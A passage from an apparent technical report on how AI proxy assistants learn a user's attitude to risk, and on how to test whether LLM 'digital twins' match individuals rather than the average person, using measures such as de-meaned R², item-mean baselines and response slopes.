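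Instructions worked worst for people whose choices departed most from expected utility theory. One such departure is the common ratio effect. Suppose Kate prefers a certain $30 to an 80 per cent chance of $45, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of $45 to a 25 per cent chance of $30. The second choice divides both chances in the first by four. This also divides both expected utilities by four, so under the theory her preference shouldn't change. The experiment tested for this effect, a related one and the reverse of each, so a participant could show up to four.

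The estimates imply that for people who showed none, the agents predicted about 77 per cent of choices from instructions and 78 per cent from past choices. For people who showed four, the figures were 61 and 68 per cent, so accuracy fell in both cases but fell more with instructions. Ellis and Huang suggest that such preferences are harder to explain. Someone who follows the theory has to convey only how much she values different sums of money, whereas Kate would also have to describe how she treats probabilities, which her past choices already reflect along with how she values money.

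The averages hide large differences between people. The agent given past choices did better for 46 per cent of participants, the agent given instructions did better for 28 per cent, and the two tied for the rest. Participants were poor at telling which agent would suit them. Excluding ties, 56 per cent handed their decisions to the better agent, not significantly more than chance. A developer who lets users pick a method shouldn't expect them to pick well without a trial.

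An agent given two of a participant's choices from the harder pairs did about as well as one given the written instructions, but two choices from the easy pairs were less useful. A developer could therefore ask the user for a couple of informative choices and also let them write instructions.

But the two sources can conflict, and models resolve the conflict differently. Claude followed the instructions in 67 per cent of such cases and GPT-5.4 in 49 per cent. Kate's proxy might therefore behave differently if the model changes, even with the same profile. The developer should decide which source has priority and tell her.

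The experiment's design probably favours past choices, because the new decisions closely resembled the old ones. An agent may learn little about choosing a restaurant from thirteen lottery choices, while "I'd rather be safe than sorry" applies to both. The experiment also scored agents against what people actually chose. If Kate had written that she wanted her agent to be bolder than she is, an agent that obeyed her would have scored badly.

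### Fitting a model of preferences

A preference model starts from comparisons. The user sees two options and picks the one she likes better, and the developer fits a score u to each option. The usual formula for the probability that she picks A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A's score is one unit higher and to 88 per cent if it is two units higher.

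Suppose an assistant asks Kate about journeys that differ mainly in the time between flights, which is three hours in A, 90 minutes in B and 45 minutes in C. She prefers A to B in 8 comparisons out of 10, and B to C in 6 out of 10. Fitting the formula gives

u(A) − u(B) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39

u(B) − u(C) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

Adding these gives a difference of about 1.79 between A and C, so

P(A over C) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.79)) ≈ 0.86

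The model predicts that Kate would choose A over C about 86 per cent of the time, although nobody asked her to compare them. In practice, the developer would make the score depend on features such as price and waiting time, so the assistant could also score journeys she has never seen. The assistant can then pick the highest-scoring journey, or the developer can use the scores to train it further.

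This method suits preferences that people can recognise but not describe. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare it to music, where someone may be unable to explain her taste but can say which of two songs she prefers. It needs many comparisons, though, and people find these harder as the options get closer in quality. A score that works for one kind of choice may also fail for another, just as someone's taste in rap may be no guide to her taste in opera.

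Careless answers are another problem. If Kate clicked at random, she would pick each option about half the time, so the fitted scores would be nearly equal and the model would treat her as indifferent between a short and a long connection. She can't easily spot this mistake in a list of scores, but she can if the assistant shows her its predictions for a few new pairs and asks whether they are right.

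### Training a risk attitude into a model

Researchers have used the same formula to train language models to a chosen attitude to risk. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, a utility function stands in for the user. The researchers generate pairs of lotteries, calculate the expected utility U of each, and record a choice according to

P(risky over safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(risky) − U(safe))))

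They then train the model on these choices. β sets how strongly a difference in utility affects the choice. With Kate's function from the previous section, u(x) = 2√x, a certain $3.85 has a utility of 3.92 and a certain $2.00 has a utility of 2.83. If β were 1, she would take the smaller sum 25 per cent of the time, which is absurd. If β were 10, she would almost never take it, but in row 6 of the price list, where the two gambles are nearly equal in utility, she would choose the safer one only about 73 per cent of the time.

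Wang and colleagues found training more stable and effective than written prompts or examples in the prompt, and they call the examples unstable. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Ellis and Huang, in which supplying past choices worked. The models may explain the difference, since Wang and colleagues used ones with 7 or 8 billion parameters and Ellis and Huang used much more capable ones. The tasks also differed, as the models had to follow a formula exactly in the first study and predict an inconsistent person in the second.

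Training a separate model for every user would be expensive. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) explores using a single model that takes the desired level of risk as an input. It compares this with a set of models that each have a fixed level, and tests levels that the training didn't include. With such an input, Kate could adjust how much risk her assistant takes. She still couldn't inspect the model's attitude to risk directly, so she would have to judge the setting by what the assistant did.

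A trained attitude is less certain to carry over to new kinds of decision, which are a bigger change than a new level of caution on a familiar task. Wang and colleagues trained and tested their models on multiple-choice questions, which are very different from booking a trip or managing savings over several months.

Research on models' default attitudes is mixed. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), five of six models kept almost the same rank for caution across three tasks. But a model can keep its rank while its degree of caution changes. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* compared models' choices in realistic scenarios with predictions from their choices between plain numbers. Anthropic's Opus 5 was more cautious than predicted in nine of 13 scenarios, while added detail made Llama bolder. Other models hardly shifted. If the same is true of trained attitudes,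 an assistant with exactly Kate's caution about lotteries could be too cautious about her holidays, and the developer can find out only by testing it on holidays.

### Sorting users into risk classes

The five-class method that Clatterbuck and colleagues propose avoids most of this machinery, because it needs only the user's 0-to-10 answer. Each class has a ready-made agent, and experts label possible actions from very safe to very risky. The labels could also come from data, for example by ranking actions according to how bad the worst 5 per cent of their outcomes are. For an international flight, the complete scheme is:

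| Answer | Class | Arrival before the flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extreme risk aversion | 6 hours |
| 2–3 | Additional risk aversion | 4 hours |
| 4–6 | Average aversion | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | Additional risk love | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | Extreme risk love | 1 hour |

Kate can see her class and what it means in practice, and can ask to move. After a few trips, the assistant can also ask whether a stopover was too long, too short or about right. If her behaviour differs a lot from her answer, the assistant can move her to another class.

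The method groups answers crudely. Users who answer 4 and 6 get the same agent, but a user who answers 7 instead of 6 loses an hour at the airport. It also relies on general self-reports, which predict behaviour in particular situations poorly.

The lottery experiment gives some indirect support to the view of Clatterbuck and colleagues that such classes may work better than learning alone. An agent that knows only two of a user's choices, each between two options, can sort people into at most four groups. Yet it predicted new choices about as well as an agent with the user's own written instructions. However, the experiment did not use the 0-to-10 question, and the groups came from choices between lotteries, the same kind of choice the agents had to predict.

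## Testing whether the assistant matches this user or the average person

Whichever method the developer used to build Kate's assistant, an obvious test is to ask them both the same questions and count how often they agree. But people don't always give the same answer twice. If Kate repeats only 80 per cent of her answers two weeks later, her assistant can't reasonably be expected to match all of them. Researchers therefore often divide the assistant's agreement with the user by her test-retest consistency, or how closely she repeats her own answers at a later date. An assistant that matched 68 per cent of Kate's answers would score 68 / 80, or 85 per cent.

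### Scores of 85 and 88 per cent

Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025), an article from the university's AI institute, describes a study in which researchers interviewed 1,052 American adults for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model then answered the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes, in each person's place. It matched the participants' answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later.

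*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment in full, and a revised version uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer asked people about their lives and views, which produced about 6,500 words per person. The participants also answered surveys and played economic games for real money. The researchers gave the model different parts of this material and had it predict answers to 150 survey questions they had withheld from it.

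| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched, per cent |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35 |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3 |
| A paragraph by the participant about herself | 59.7 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3 |
| Interview | 69.4 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8 |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5 |

A simulation's score is more informative when compared with the score from giving the most common answer to every question, which requires no knowledge of the individual. The most common answers score 59.3, the best simulation scores 72.8, and the participants' own second answers score 79.5. The best simulation therefore covers 13.5 of the 20.2 points between the most common answers and the participants' second answers, or two thirds, while demographic facts cover only a twentieth. Dividing by the participants' score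 instead gives the best simulation about 92 per cent, but it also gives the most common answers about 75 per cent.

Test-retest consistency isn't a strict upper limit either. Accidents such as a misread question or a bad mood affect both sets of Kate's answers. An assistant that always answered according to her settled views would add no accidents of its own, so its answers could match her first set more closely than her second set does.

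The interview didn't help in the economic games, in which participants decided how much money to share or entrust to a stranger. The average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, 0.27 with demographic facts alone and 0.21 for the participants' own second decisions. For a proxy that will handle money, this result matters more than the score for attitudes.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, ran a similar test and published the data, which several later studies have reused. They asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions about their backgrounds, personalities, thinking skills and economic preferences, in four sessions that took about two and a half hours altogether. The last session repeated 88 questions from the earlier ones, taken from well-known experiments on judgement and from a study of prices. Digital twins received the participants' other answers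 and predicted these. For questions with a numerical scale, the score is the same partial-credit measure as in *Synthetic Personalities*:

accuracy = 1 − |prediction − answer| / range of the scale

Twins that used GPT-4.1-mini had an accuracy of 71.7 per cent. The participants matched their own earlier answers with 81.7 per cent accuracy, so the twins reached about 88 per cent of test-retest consistency. Toubia and colleagues also tried other models, prompts and formats, and accuracy ranged from 67.9 to 71.9 per cent. Random guesses had an accuracy of 59.2 per cent. Toubia and colleagues didn't compare the twins with the average human answer, which is much harder to beat than a random guess.

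On one of the repeated questions, a choice between a safer and a riskier lottery, the real participants were divided, but every twin chose the safer one. Nate's and Kate's twins would therefore have been identical on the trait that separates Nate from Kate.

### Why average error misleads

Suppose three users answer a question on a scale from 0 to 100, and two assistants predict their answers:

| User's answer | Assistant that always says 50 | Assistant that exaggerates |
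|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 50 | 90 |
| Average error | 13.3 | 13.3 |

Each assistant is wrong by 20 points about two users and right about one, so both have an average error of (20 + 0 + 20) / 3 = 13.3. Only the exaggerating assistant tells the users apart. It ranks them correctly but doubles their distance from 50, so it would present a mildly cautious user as a very cautious one. A developer who noticed this could halve every distance from 50 and get all three answers right. This kind of correction can't help the assistant that always answers 50, because its answers are the same for every user.

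In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found the same split between error and discrimination in real data. They ran 19 new studies with Twin-2K-500 participants, covering 164 outcomes on subjects such as hiring algorithms and the sharing of misinformation, and put the same questions to the participants' twins. For each outcome they calculated the correlation across people, which shows whether people who gave higher answers tended to have twins that did too.

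| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full profile | 0.748 | 0.20 |

(The correlation with no information is above zero because some participants saw different versions of the same question.)

Twins given the full profile were not significantly more accurate than twins given demographic facts, but they were better at telling people apart. They still did this poorly. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 means that the twins would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

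### Removing the average from the score

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) offers a test for this problem. The item mean is the average human answer to a question, and a person's deviation is their answer minus the item mean. If people on average rate their willingness to try a restaurant without a reservation at 60, and Kate rates hers at 40, her deviation is −20. Only the −20 is specific to Kate, since an assistant can learn the 60 from general knowledge.

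Predictions can match the average answer to each question, the spread of answers, or each person's own answers. In the earlier example, the assistant that swapped the Nates and Kates got the average and the spread right but was wrong about every person. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical studies that used language models in place of people. Only six compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of the six checked whether the average answer to each question would have been a better prediction.

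To measure the link with the individual, Ahn and colleagues subtract the item mean m from the person's answer z and from the model's prediction ẑ:

d = z − m

d̂ = ẑ − m

De-meaned R² is the squared correlation between d and d̂ over all people and questions. It runs from 0, when the predictions contain no information about who deviates from the average, to 1, when they follow the deviations perfectly. The exaggerating assistant in the three-user example has a de-meaned R² of 1, so a high value doesn't rule out exaggeration. A tester also needs to compare the spread of the predictions with that of the real answers.

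Ahn and colleagues applied this measure to predictions from four sets of data. They also calculated the accuracy of a baseline that predicts each person's answer from the average of other people's answers:

| Data | Model | De-meaned R², per cent | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the item mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 studies by Peng and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 4.4 | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 5.3 | 72.7 | 75.6 |
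| Survey on the 2016 US election | GPT-3 | 10.8 | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| 40 social science studies | Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | 1.8 | 71.4 | 73.3 |

The item mean was more accurate than the model in all four cases. On Twin-2K-500, it reached about 93 per cent of test-retest consistency without using any information about the person. The twins reached 89 per cent when Ahn and colleagues recalculated the score.

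The item mean is used as a baseline to show how well a prediction can score while ignoring Kate. If it scores 76, then a score of 76 can't be evidence that an assistant knows her. This holds even though the item mean uses other people's answers to the same question, which the model has never seen. That advantage would make the comparison unfair if anybody were proposing the item mean as a product, since a proxy will often face questions that no survey has asked.

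A correlation can mislead in the same way as accuracy if the tester calculates it across questions instead of across people. Some statements get more agreement than others from almost everybody, so an assistant that gives average answers will produce a pattern similar to Kate's. In the data from the 19 studies, participants' answers had an average correlation across questions of 0.35 with their twins' answers and 0.42 with the average answers of other people.

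The twins' small de-meaned R² did come from information in each person's own profile. Ahn and colleagues shuffled the predictions from the 19 studies among the participants 10,000 times, so that each person received predictions meant for someone else. De-meaned R² fell from 4.44 per cent to 0.036 per cent or less. Any developer can easily run the same check, though it doesn't show which part of the profile the predictions depend on.

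### How much of the deviation is predictable

A de-meaned R² of 5 per cent could mean that the twins predict poorly or that people answer erratically. If Kate's deviations were mostly accidents, no assistant could predict them. The repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 can distinguish these explanations, because deviations that persist when people answer again about four weeks later are not accidents.

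Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61.2 per cent of the variance in deviations is stable and the other 38.8 per cent is noise. The stable share is the highest de-meaned R² that any predictor could reach, and it equals the correlation between people's deviations on the two occasions. Using people's earlier answers to predict their later ones would therefore give a de-meaned R² of 0.612², or about 37 per cent.

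| Predictor of deviations in Twin-2K-500 | De-meaned R², per cent |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini with the person's profile | 5.3 |
| Ridge regression on the same records | 15.4 |
| The person's own earlier answers | about 37 |
| A perfect predictor of the stable part | 61.2 |

Ridge regression is a standard statistical method for predicting one quantity from many others while limiting the influence of each. In the 19 studies, it reached 9.0 per cent and GPT-4.1 reached 4.4 per cent. Ridge regression had an advantage because it learned from other participants' answers to each question. Even so, its result shows that the records contained information about individuals that the language model didn't use.

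But 9 per cent is also far below the stable share, so better use of the same records would not solve the whole problem. Peng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with another statistical method, trained on up to 650 participants' answers to each question. Its correlation across people stayed below 0.29, so it explained at most about 8 per cent of the variance. More than 500 answers about a person's character, abilities and habits are apparently little help in predicting how she will respond to an unfamiliar question.

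The reason becomes clearer when the stable part is divided in two. Suppose these are Kate's settled ratings of her willingness to take three risks:

| Risk | Item mean | Kate | Deviation | Her general tendency | Particular to this question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restaurant reservation | 60 | 40 | −20 | −5 | −15 |
| A short connection between flights | 40 | 30 | −10 | −5 | −5 |
| Changing jobs | 30 | 45 | +15 | −5 | +20 |

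Her deviations average −5, so she is slightly more cautious than most people. Ahn and colleagues call this general tendency the person signal. They call what is left of her deviation on each question, after subtracting that average, the person-by-item signal. An assistant that used only her general tendency would portray her as a little too bold about restaurants and much too timid about changing jobs.

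In Twin-2K-500, the person signal accounts for 6.4 per cent of the variance in deviations and the person-by-item signal for 54.8 per cent. The twins recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers recovered 58 per cent of the person-by-item signal.

These figures count against simple profiles, such as the 0-to-10 rating that would put Kate in one of five risk classes, because one rating can supply only her general tendency. But the ratio of 8.5 comes from questions on very different subjects. The general tendency may matter more when all the questions are about risk, as the German survey of risk-taking suggests.

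### Where the twins did better and worse

The twins in Twin-2K-500 did much better on the ten questions about whether the participant supported particular policies, recovering person-by-item signal worth 13.4 per cent of the variance in deviations, out of an available 55.7 per cent. On the 29 other questions, they recovered 0.4 per cent out of 49.7. People's views were equally settled on both sets of questions, so the difference lies in the twins. The profile included each person's party and ideology, which bear directly on policies but not on most of the other questions. Ahn and colleagues can't tell whether the profiles lacked relevant information on the other questions or the model failed to use it.

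In the 19 studies, however, correlations across people were lower for political outcomes than for others, and lower where one answer was more socially acceptable. They were higher for questions about personality and how people deal with technology. A profile that predicts support for a familiar policy may still predict answers to a new political question poorly.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, made the twins look more human as a group but less like the individuals they stood for. After Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread, but the person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 per cent of the variance. In Twin-2K-500, light fine-tuning of GPT-4.1-mini reduced that signal from 5.7 to 0.5 per cent. A developer who looked only at the spread of answers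 would have mistaken the GPT-4.1 result for an improvement.

Park and colleagues, by contrast, raised the accuracy of an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 69.0 to 75.2 per cent by fine-tuning it, which made it more accurate than Opus 5.5. Fine-tuning probably helped because they trained the model on other participants' answers to the same questions used in the test. Results from the 40 social science studies in the earlier table support this explanation. One fine-tuned model had a de-meaned R² of 7.6 per cent on the studies in its training data but only 0.7 per cent on new ones, where an ordinary GPT-4o-mini reached 1.8 per cent. Fine-tuning may therefore suit an assistant that handles the same few decisions for thousands of users better than one that answers Kate's e-mail and faces new questions every day.

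### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also describe five patterns in the twins' errors. One is that the twins' answers varied less than people's did, on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Another is that twins rely on stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of a twin with a full profile differed on average by 0.25 from the person's own answers, but by only 0.13 from the answers of a twin with only demographic facts. So Kate's twin would resemble a generic woman of her age, education and politics more than it resembled Kate.

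Twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. A developer who tests an assistant on colleagues may therefore get a better result than most customers will.

The twins' opinions were also slanted. Compared with their human originals, the twins expressed more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare and more acceptance of algorithms in hiring. They also described targeted advertising as less of an intrusion on privacy, so a proxy with the same slant might consent to tracking that its user would refuse.

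Finally, the twins were too rational and too well informed. They tended to know facts their originals did not, and they avoided many common reasoning mistakes. In one of the experiments that Toubia and colleagues repeated, participants considered a vaccine that had a 5 per cent chance of killing them but protected them from a flu that had a 10 per cent chance of killing them. About 45 per cent of participants refused it, compared with 4 per cent of their twins. If Kate would refuse the vaccine, a proxy that tells her doctor she accepts it has misrepresented her, although some users might be glad of an assistant that calculates better than they do.

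Park and colleagues measured eight distortions, including some of these. Compared with demographic facts alone, the interview and survey answers roughly halved seven of them but didn't reduce the eighth, excess rationality in the economic games.

### How many people could the twins replace?

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, translate the weak link with individuals into a practical quantity. Suppose a researcher plans to survey 1,000 people but reaches only 900. A statistical method can combine the 900 real answers with twins' predictions for other people, and the result may be as precise as 1,000 real answers. How much the twins contribute depends on ρ, the correlation between people and their twins after removing the average of each experimental group:

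largest possible reduction in variance = ρ²

To replace the missing tenth of the sample, the twins need a ρ² of at least 0.1, which means a ρ of about 0.32.

Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500. The median ρ was 0.028 and the highest was 0.26. Since 0.26² is about 0.067, even the best twins could have replaced at most 67 of the 1,000 people. They also simulated the shortfall 500 times for each experiment, and the twins never made up for it.

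The experiments confirm that twins can match people well on average without matching them well individually. In one experiment, people chose differently depending on whether the question described the outcomes as gains or losses. The twins reproduced this effect fairly well, at 0.94 standard deviations compared with 0.76 for people, but their ρ was 0.003. In the experiment with the highest ρ, the twins' average effect went in the wrong direction.

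Mistakes are also less of a problem for a survey researcher than for the user of a proxy. The researcher can use 900 real answers to correct the twins' average error, and individual mistakes partly cancel out in the total. If Kate's proxy sends a colleague a wrong answer, a later mistake won't cancel it out.

### Results with later models

Most of these results come from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, and newer models have so far brought uneven gains. In the 19 studies, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models had a lower de-meaned R² than GPT-4.1. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* repeated the Twin-2K-500 test with six other models and found accuracies from 67.8 to 72.0 per cent, almost the same range as before. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than chance. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the 16 effects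 seen in the human experiments, while the other five models reproduced between five and seven, but it was no more accurate about individuals.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-27B on questions that should have been easier, about how Democrats and Republicans see each other. The profiles stated each person's party. GPT-5.4's average correlation was 0.22, compared with 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini, and Qwen3.8 did slightly worse than the previous version.

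In the best recent result, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted people's answers on the General Social Survey clearly more accurately than always guessing the most common answer. This conflicts with the finding that models do worse than predicting the item mean. The choice of model is probably not the main reason for the conflict, because information about the person made a larger difference. With the same interview and survey answers, Qwen3.5-27B was only 3.8 points less accurate than Opus 5.5, while Opus 5.5 lost 12.4 points when it received only demographic facts.

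The results also seem to depend on the kind of question. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion and family, which people discuss when they talk about their lives for two hours, whereas the Twin-2K-500 test uses puzzles, lotteries and prices. *Psychometric Comparability* also suggests that relevance matters, because twins predicted personality traits nearly as well from a relevant selection of a person's answers as from all of them. Opus 5.5 had no success with the economic games, and an interview about someone's life has little to do with those.

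This explanation still needs a direct test. Exact agreement on survey answers and de-meaned R² are different scores, so the results for Opus 5.5 can't be compared directly with the others. The less favourable findings also overlap, because the 19 studies, the reconstructed experiments and the test of six models all used people from the Twin-2K-500 panel. A weakness in that panel's questions would affect all of them.

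### When a rough match is enough

Defenders of digital twins can reply that many tasks don't need a precise match. Ahn and colleagues accept this for research, because a study of average opinion needs only correct averages. Rough accuracy might also be enough for an assistant when users hardly differ, or when they would be happy with any answer within a wide range.

A developer can test this reply by using the item mean in place of the twin. If an accuracy of about 75 per cent is enough, the item mean will usually do as well as the twin did in the four sets of data, and the developer doesn't need two hours of the user's life story to produce it. In that case, the reply supports an assistant that openly follows common practice, but not one that claims to speak for Kate.

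Overall accuracy also hides which decisions go wrong. Suppose Kate's colleagues put 20 yes-or-no questions to her proxy, and she agrees with the majority of people on 16 of them. A proxy that always gives the majority's answer gets those 16 right and the other four wrong. Another proxy gets 13 of the ordinary questions right and three of the unusual ones, which also makes 16. If the unusual questions include her refusal to work on Sundays, a mistake there may cost her three times as much as a mistake about the time of a meeting:

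Majority answers: 4 × 3 = 12

Personal answers: 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6

If all mistakes were equally serious, the two proxies would tie. The personal one is better whenever a mistake on an unusual question is more serious than one on an ordinary question. The majority proxy will also repeat its four mistakes every time the subject comes up.

Kate's colleagues also have reason to care whether the proxy matches her or the average person. They could have guessed the majority's answer without asking anyone, so the proxy is useful to them only if it shows where Kate differs. A rough match is good enough for ordering stationery in her name, but not for finding out what she in particular thinks.

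### A short protocol

A developer can combine these checks in a test that takes a few weeks:

1. Write at least 40 questions about decisions the assistant will really make, with answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Keep these questions, and close variants of them, out of the user profile.
2. Ask the user to answer them before she sees any of the assistant's answers, and again two to four weeks later. Ask at least 50 other people as well, and calculate the item means from their answers alone.
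3. Run the assistant with the user's profile, with no profile, and with the profiles of several other users. Keep the model and its settings the same throughout.
4. Compare the average errors of the assistant and the item mean. If the item mean does as well, the assistant's accuracy is no evidence that it represents this user.
5. Subtract the item means, then calculate the correlation between the user's deviations and the assistant's. It should be well above the correlation with other users' profiles. Her own second set of answers shows how high it could reasonably be.
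6. Compare the size of the deviations. If the assistant's are much smaller than the user's, it is pulling her towards the average, and if they are much larger, it is exaggerating.
7. Look separately at each subject, and at the ten questions on which the user is furthest from the average. Restrict the assistant to the subjects on which it passes.

With 40 questions, a developer can detect only a strong match for a single user, because a correlation below about 0.31 could easily be chance. With 100 questions, that threshold falls to about 0.20. A developer with many users can pool their results to detect weaker links, but a good pooled result doesn't guarantee a good match for each user.

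Kate can run a smaller version of the test herself. She writes down her own answers, then asks the assistant the same questions twice, once with its memory of her switched on and once with it off. Where she disagrees with the answer given without memory, she counts how often switching memory on moves the answer closer to hers and how often it moves it further away or leaves it unchanged. The answers without memory are only a substitute for the human average, since the model has its own slant, but they are the answers she would get from an assistant that had no information about her.

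## Testing what causes the match

An assistant can pass all of these checks without anyone knowing which facts about Kate it used. As long as she remains a cautious nurse in a generally cautious profession, her interview and her job suggest the same answers, so more questions about her past choices won't show which one the assistant relied on.

Agreement is also weaker evidence on questions that most people answer alike. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), models without a profile did better on these questions than on questions that divide people, while models with a profile did better on the divisive ones. A test full of questions that people agree on therefore mostly measures how the model answers without a profile.

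Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, criticise checking a model against people in one setting and then trusting it in a related one, because the check can't rule out systematic errors in the new setting. They cite a comparison covering 156 experiments, in which models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects that the original studies had found. But the models also produced significant effects in up to 83 per cent of the cases where people had shown none, which a test of only the real effects would have missed.

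To find the cause of a match, a tester has to change one possible cause and hold the others fixed. These experiments put the earlier conditions on a proxy into practice:

| What the tester changes | What the tester keeps | What a good proxy's answers do |
|---|---|---|
| One attitude in the profile | Model and wording | Follow on that subject and stay the same elsewhere |
| The underlying model | Profile and wording | Stay nearly the same |
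| Wording or irrelevant details | Profile and model | Stay nearly the same |
| Demographic facts | The user's own statements, and the model | Stay the same where the user has spoken for herself |

### The response slope

The response slope is the assistant's change divided by the user's change:

slope = (A<sub>2</sub> − A<sub>1</sub>) / (U<sub>2</sub> − U<sub>1</sub>)

Suppose Kate rates her willingness to try a restaurant without a reservation at 30 out of 100, and her assistant answers 45 for her. The tester then edits her profile to say 70, and the assistant answers 55:

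(55 − 45) / (70 − 30) = 10 / 40 = 0.25

The assistant moved in the right direction, but only a quarter as far as it should have. A slope of 1 means it follows the user fully, and a slope of 0 means it ignores her. If the slope is above 1, it moves too far, and if the slope is below 0, it moves the wrong way.

In the toy model A = wU + (1 − w)M, the slope equals w, so the same two answers also determine the default, M. Since 45 = 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × M, M must be 50. The tester can check this by asking the question with no profile. An answer far from 50 would mean the assistant isn't simply blending the user's view with a default.

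Testing only two points on a scale can't show whether the response is even across it. In an auction experiment in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), language models set reserve prices, the lowest prices at which a seller will sell. An instruction to seek risk raised the prices, but an instruction to avoid risk left them about the same as no instruction did, probably because the models were already cautious. A tester who tried only the instruction to seek risk would have overestimated how well the models could represent someone like Kate.

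*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) used more levels, giving Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct eight descriptions of a person's attitude to risk. The model then played a foraging game in which richer locations carried a greater danger of attack. The risk preference measured from its choices rose steadily across the eight descriptions. This is encouraging, but a model can put the levels in the right order and still make every step between them too small.

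Training can bring the slope close to 1. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, trained an open model to choose investments with a risk aversion of 0.0001 in one version and 0.0045 in another. The choices of the trained models implied values of 0.000087 and 0.004560, so the slope was

(0.004560 − 0.000087) / (0.0045 − 0.0001) ≈ 1.02

The targets came from a formula, however, and a formula is more consistent than a person.

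A slope of 1 is the right target only if U and A are answers to the same question. Otherwise the tester has to know how much the user's own choice would change. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, whatever your attitude to risk. Yet when *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) told models to be risk averse, they bid an average of 4.71 below that value, compared with 2.67 below it without the instruction. An instruction to seek risk made Claude bid 8.40 too much. If Kate understands the auction and would bid the same amount however cautious she felt, her assistant's bid should not change either.

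A low slope can have causes other than a vague profile. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* reports an experiment in which models received a person's true scores on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits, and filled in a personality questionnaire for that person. The scores helped, but for most models they weren't enough to reproduce the person's answers. A better interview would not have fixed this, because the models already had the correct scores.

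### Answers that should not move

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, tested whether changing one of a simulated user's attitudes also changes unrelated choices. They reversed the user's attitude to risk and then asked about other things, such as whether the user would prefer a phone case in vivid tangerine or muted pewter. When the user's profile didn't mention such tastes, these choices shifted in all 13 models they tried.

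This could be a guess about a missing fact, so Ren and colleagues added a sentence saying that the user had no preference. They tested five models on 477 invented situations, some about risk and colour and others about patience and sound. Reversing the first attitude moved the probability of an unrelated choice by more than 15 percentage points in 38 to 76 per cent of the situations, depending on the model. When the profile instead stated a definite preference, shifts this large occurred in at most 3.6 per cent.

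This is a problem for a proxy because most users have no preference about most things. The shifts can also affect choices that matter. In 60 investment decisions, the models chose between a volatile fund and a stable one, and the prompt said the brochure colours were random. Changing the user from cautious to bold raised the probability of choosing the volatile fund by 95 percentage points when its brochure was vivid and the other was muted, but by only 69.5 points when the colours were swapped. This difference came from three of the five models, and the other two showed almost none.

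Asking the assistant what it knows about the user wouldn't reveal the fault. Two of the models with a large difference correctly reported that the user had no colour preference at least 97 per cent of the time. Kate's assistant could likewise summarise her profile perfectly and then let a brochure influence what it buys.

Ren and colleagues traced most of the effect to the moment when a model compares the options and draws directly on the description of the user's attitude to risk. Blocking direct access to that description reduced the unrelated shifts by 72 to 88 per cent. But it also removed about 97 per cent of the model's response to risk in decisions where risk was relevant, so it isn't a usable fix.

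Buchanan and Foster found that moving an investment to another place in the list, or adding a third one that was clearly worse, could change the value a model attached to the investment. The models usually kept the same ranking, and the instability showed only when two options were almost equally attractive. Testers should therefore use choices between nearly equal options. For Kate, the sixth row of the lottery list is more informative than the first, where anyone would pick the safer gamble.

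### A grid of profiles and models

The next experiment gives the same profiles to several models. Suppose Kate's own answer is 30 and Nate's is 70, and two models answer for both of them:

| Profile | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kate | 35 | 55 | 45 |
| Nate | 45 | 65 | 55 |
| Average | 40 | 60 | 50 |

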